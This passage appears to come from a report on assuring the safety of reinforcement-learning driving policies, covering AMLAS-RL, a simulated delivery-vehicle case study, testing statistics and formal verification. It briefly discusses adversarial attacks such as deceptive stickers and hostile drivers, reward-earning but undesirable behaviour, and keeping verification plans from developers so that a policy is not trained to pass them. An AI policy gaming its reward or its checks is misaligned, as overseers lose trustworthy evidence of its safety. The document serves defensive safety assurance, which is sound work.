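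If a car must recognise pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away, engineers first decide how much of this task falls to the learned component, given any backup sensor or human supervision. They then set measurable requirements for that component. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Security requirements are included only if they affect safety, so they would cover resistance to a sticker that hides pedestrians but not keeping the weights secret from a rival.

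AMLAS was mainly a method for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component | None |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable targets for the model | Targets concern whole sequences of actions |
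| 3. Data | Prepare datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
| 4. Learning | Build and test candidate models | The development log includes the reward |
| 5. Verification | Check the chosen model against the requirements | Tests look for behaviour that earns reward but is undesirable |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model within the whole system and log its errors | The log records the steps that led to each error |

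The third stage changes most because a reward-trained policy produces its own data as it drives, so engineers cannot inspect that data before training begins, as they can with a fixed set of labelled images. A policy that learns early to stay in the slow lane will generate few examples of leaving the fast lane, and engineers could not have found that gap beforehand.

The AMLAS criteria for data are accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance. Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to the training process. The simulator must reproduce real motion accurately and cover the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Its sensor readings must resemble those from the real vehicle. The training plan must make the policy explore widely and return to situations it does not yet handle well.

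Developers design the reward in the fourth stage, but it influences which situations the policy visits, and therefore the quality of the data planned in the third stage. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work. Their method allows developers to repeat the third stage after each change to the reward, but this could take a lot of work.

An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, which prevents them from training the policy to pass it.

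### A vehicle that nearly passed

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It had to reach a goal before its energy ran out while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The policy received 48 distance readings and set the speed of each wheel. The reward function gave a reward for getting closer to the goal, a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone, and a large penalty for hitting the obstacle.

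The developers' 1,000 trials met all three requirements. The verification team then ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Ordinary starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

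The vehicle failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. They did not carry out the sixth stage. The failure supports the method, because the separate verification plan exposed a weakness that the developers' random trials had missed. An attacker would look for this sort of weakness, since a hostile driver could deliberately put a car in an awkward starting position.

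The passes are weak evidence that the requirements were met. A success rate measured over 500 trials has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so 60.8% doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%. Similarly, 57.6% over 250 trials doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60%. The second requirement limited the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests checked only the average. An average of 15.5 steps could include many trips well over 20.

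The paper also appears to contain two misprints. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for collisions, and the formal version of the requirements swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software was correct, but a swapped sign in a real reward function could cause great harm. An assurance case should therefore include evidence that someone independent has checked both the code and the document.

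The example is much simpler than driving. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they do not consider an attacker. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, which would at least test the simulator's accuracy.

### An argument for a policy under attack

A carmaker could extend this method to attackers. Suppose it has post-trained a policy for driver assistance on motorways, and wants to support the following claim:

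*An attacker with the means listed below has no practical way to make this version of the system cause a serious collision.*

The claim depends on assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker owns the same car and has obtained the policy's weights.
- They can place printed objects on or near the road and drive a second car.
- They can deceive one type of sensor at a time.
- They cannot alter the training data, the updates or the signals inside the car. Separate arguments would have to cover those.

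The carmaker also has to assume whether, and how quickly, the driver will react. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, as in the openpilot simulations, may prevent some collisions, but the evidence should also cover drivers who don't react at all.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks on the finished policy fail | An independent team trains hostile drivers and designs camera attacks against it, with a stated budget | A more inventive attacker |
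| The simulator predicts real outcomes | The team repeats a sample of the attacks on a test track | Effects that the simulator leaves out, such as glare |
| Runtime checks stop the remaining attacks | The same attacks with the checks active, counting collisions and needless braking | A check that relies on the deceived sensor |
| The carmaker would notice attacks on the road | Records of driver interventions and emergency braking, and staged attacks to test the analysts | A single attack that looks like an accident |

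The team should try some attacks on the track even when the simulator predicts that they will fail. Any of these attacks that would work on a road would otherwise be missing from the safety argument. This is a more serious error than when an attack works in simulation but fails on the track, which only wastes an afternoon of testing.

The last two rows address a common criticism of AMLAS. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that the method concentrates on evidence from development. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component while it runs, and argues that it can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Engineers then use the logged violations to improve the model or its safety rules. A monitor like this could detect that twenty cars had braked for no reason at the same junction, which would justify inspecting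 the signs there.

The first row is the weakest because a failed search for attacks may only mean that the search was poor, a risk illustrated by the later attacks on KataGo. A carmaker could test its attack team by planting known weaknesses in copies of the policy. If the team found 18 out of 20, it would probably find most real weaknesses of the same kinds, but the result would be little evidence that it could find kinds nobody had thought to plant.

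### Testing without failures

If a policy fails in a proportion *p* of situations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that fatal accidents are rare in this way takes an enormous amount of driving. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives the example of a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, where demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.6 billion km. The same calculation gives roughly 2 billion km for a test with no fatal accidents, so the larger figure presumably allows for a few.

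For accidents, this is only a matter of cost. With an attacker, the formula answers the wrong question:

risk in ordinary traffic = average of fail(x), over situations x as they occur

risk from an attacker = largest fail(x), over situations x the attacker can create

Here fail(x) is the chance that the policy fails in situation x. Suppose the policy always fails in one kind of cut-in, which makes up one in a million ordinary encounters. A company that runs 10,000 random tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and if it sees none, it would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is probably below 0.03%. But an attacker who knows about the cut-in can make the policy fail every time by performing it.

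Testing with attacks instead of ordinary traffic helps, but it can't rule out a successful attack. Suppose a company tests 300 stickers generated at random by a program, and none of them fools the system. The company can conclude that probably fewer than 1% of that program's stickers work. But if the true figure is just under 1%, an attacker who generates 300 more stickers with the same program has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The test also doesn't show how often stickers from a better program would work.

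The tests are also probably not independent. Three hundred cut-in tests that differ only in the colour of the other car are closer to one independent test than to 300.

### What proofs can cover

Formal verification can cover every situation in a defined range, including untested ones. For a neural network, engineers usually calculate how much the output can change when the inputs vary within set limits. For example, if a unit calculates max(0, 2x − 1) and x is between 0.2 and 0.8, its output must be between 0 and 0.6. Repeating this for each layer gives limits on the steering angle.

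The limits can be too wide to be useful. For example, if the next layer subtracts one such unit from another that always has the same value, the true result is 0, but a simple calculation that treats the units separately gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Better methods track how the units depend on the same input and divide the input range into smaller pieces, which takes more computing.

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues applied such a method to four steering networks in the CARLA simulator. They trained the networks by imitation, two on clear images only and two on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The smallest had 5,152 units and the largest 101,888. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 20 mph.

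For each point on the route, they blended a clear image with a degraded one:

image(s) = clear image + s · (degraded image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then had one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It calculated how far the steering could change for any value of s. Ghalan and colleagues compared the result with the largest steering error that would still keep the car in its lane, about 0.84 degrees if the error lasted 1.9 seconds.

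Without any further simulated driving, the calculation identified conditions in which the networks trained on clear images failed. It also provided preliminary evidence of failures between the tested conditions. One network appeared safe at the levels of fog or darkness a test would have used, but performed worst somewhere between them. A calculation for 133 points on one road took minutes on a single graphics processor.

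This is useful evidence about weather, but it is not protection against an attacker, who can choose an image that isn't a blend of a clear scene and a foggy one. *Certified robustness* addresses attackers more directly, by proving that no small change to the input can alter the output by more than a set amount:

|π(o + δ) − π(o)| ≤ tolerance, for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε

This matches the attacker who falsifies observations inside the car, but the calculation must allow every input to vary separately, and even the smallest of the four steering networks takes 7,056 input values. A range wide enough to include night-time would also include images that no camera could produce, so Ghalan and colleagues regard such ranges as a poor model of natural disturbances. A proof for a small ε would not cover a conspicuous sticker.

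Size is another obstacle. Huawei's small public model has 58 million parameters, and although parameters are not the same as units, the gap is very large. Depth adds to the problem, as Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks had limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of units. The tolerable steering error also shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 mph it would be about 0.09 degrees, if the error still lasted 1.9 seconds.

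Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They began with the physics of driving in a single lane, and proved with a theorem prover which accelerations can never lead to a collision, however long the journey. A simpler example of theirs shows the principle. A car is at distance *p* from a wall, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. It stays clear of the wall if every velocity *v* it chooses satisfies:

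p + T·v > 0

Negative velocities point towards the wall. With T = 0.5 seconds, a car 10 m from the wall may approach at any speed below 20 m/s, because it can choose a new velocity before it arrives.

A car can use a condition like this while driving, much as Mobileye's fixed rules do. If the policy assigns a 60% probability to holding speed, 30% to braking and 10% to accelerating, and only braking satisfies the condition, the car brakes. Engineers can also check the network in advance by searching for any situation where it would choose a forbidden action. Prebet and colleagues did this for two networks and identified all their unsafe behaviour within the model.

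They traced many of the failures to the training simulator, whose rules differed slightly from the written specification of the task. This supports the requirement in AMLAS-RL for evidence about the simulator, and suggests that a proof can help provide it.

The proof also covers some hostile driving, because the car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time within the assumed limits. But there is only one lane, so no car can cut in, and the proof, like Mobileye's rules, assumes that the measured distances are correct.

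### UL 4600 and published safety cases

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires the developer of an autonomous product to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the complete product is safe. The case covers the vehicle, its maintenance and how people use it, and an assessor checks whether it is coherent. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a Level 2 system falls outside its usual scope.

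None of the Huawei, Momenta and Mobileye documents discussed earlier is a safety case for a reward-trained policy. Huawei's researchers published test results and Mobileye's published an argument for fixed rules, but neither publication connects a claim about a particular car on sale to the full evidence for it. Imrie and colleagues cite a complete academic safety case for a reward-trained component in the Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. That safety case used three stages of AMLAS, applied after the component already existed.

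A carmaker has a legitimate reason not to publish its full safety case, because a list of attacks that nearly worked would help attackers. It could still show the full case to an approval authority, even though the UN rules require a safety case only for automated driving.
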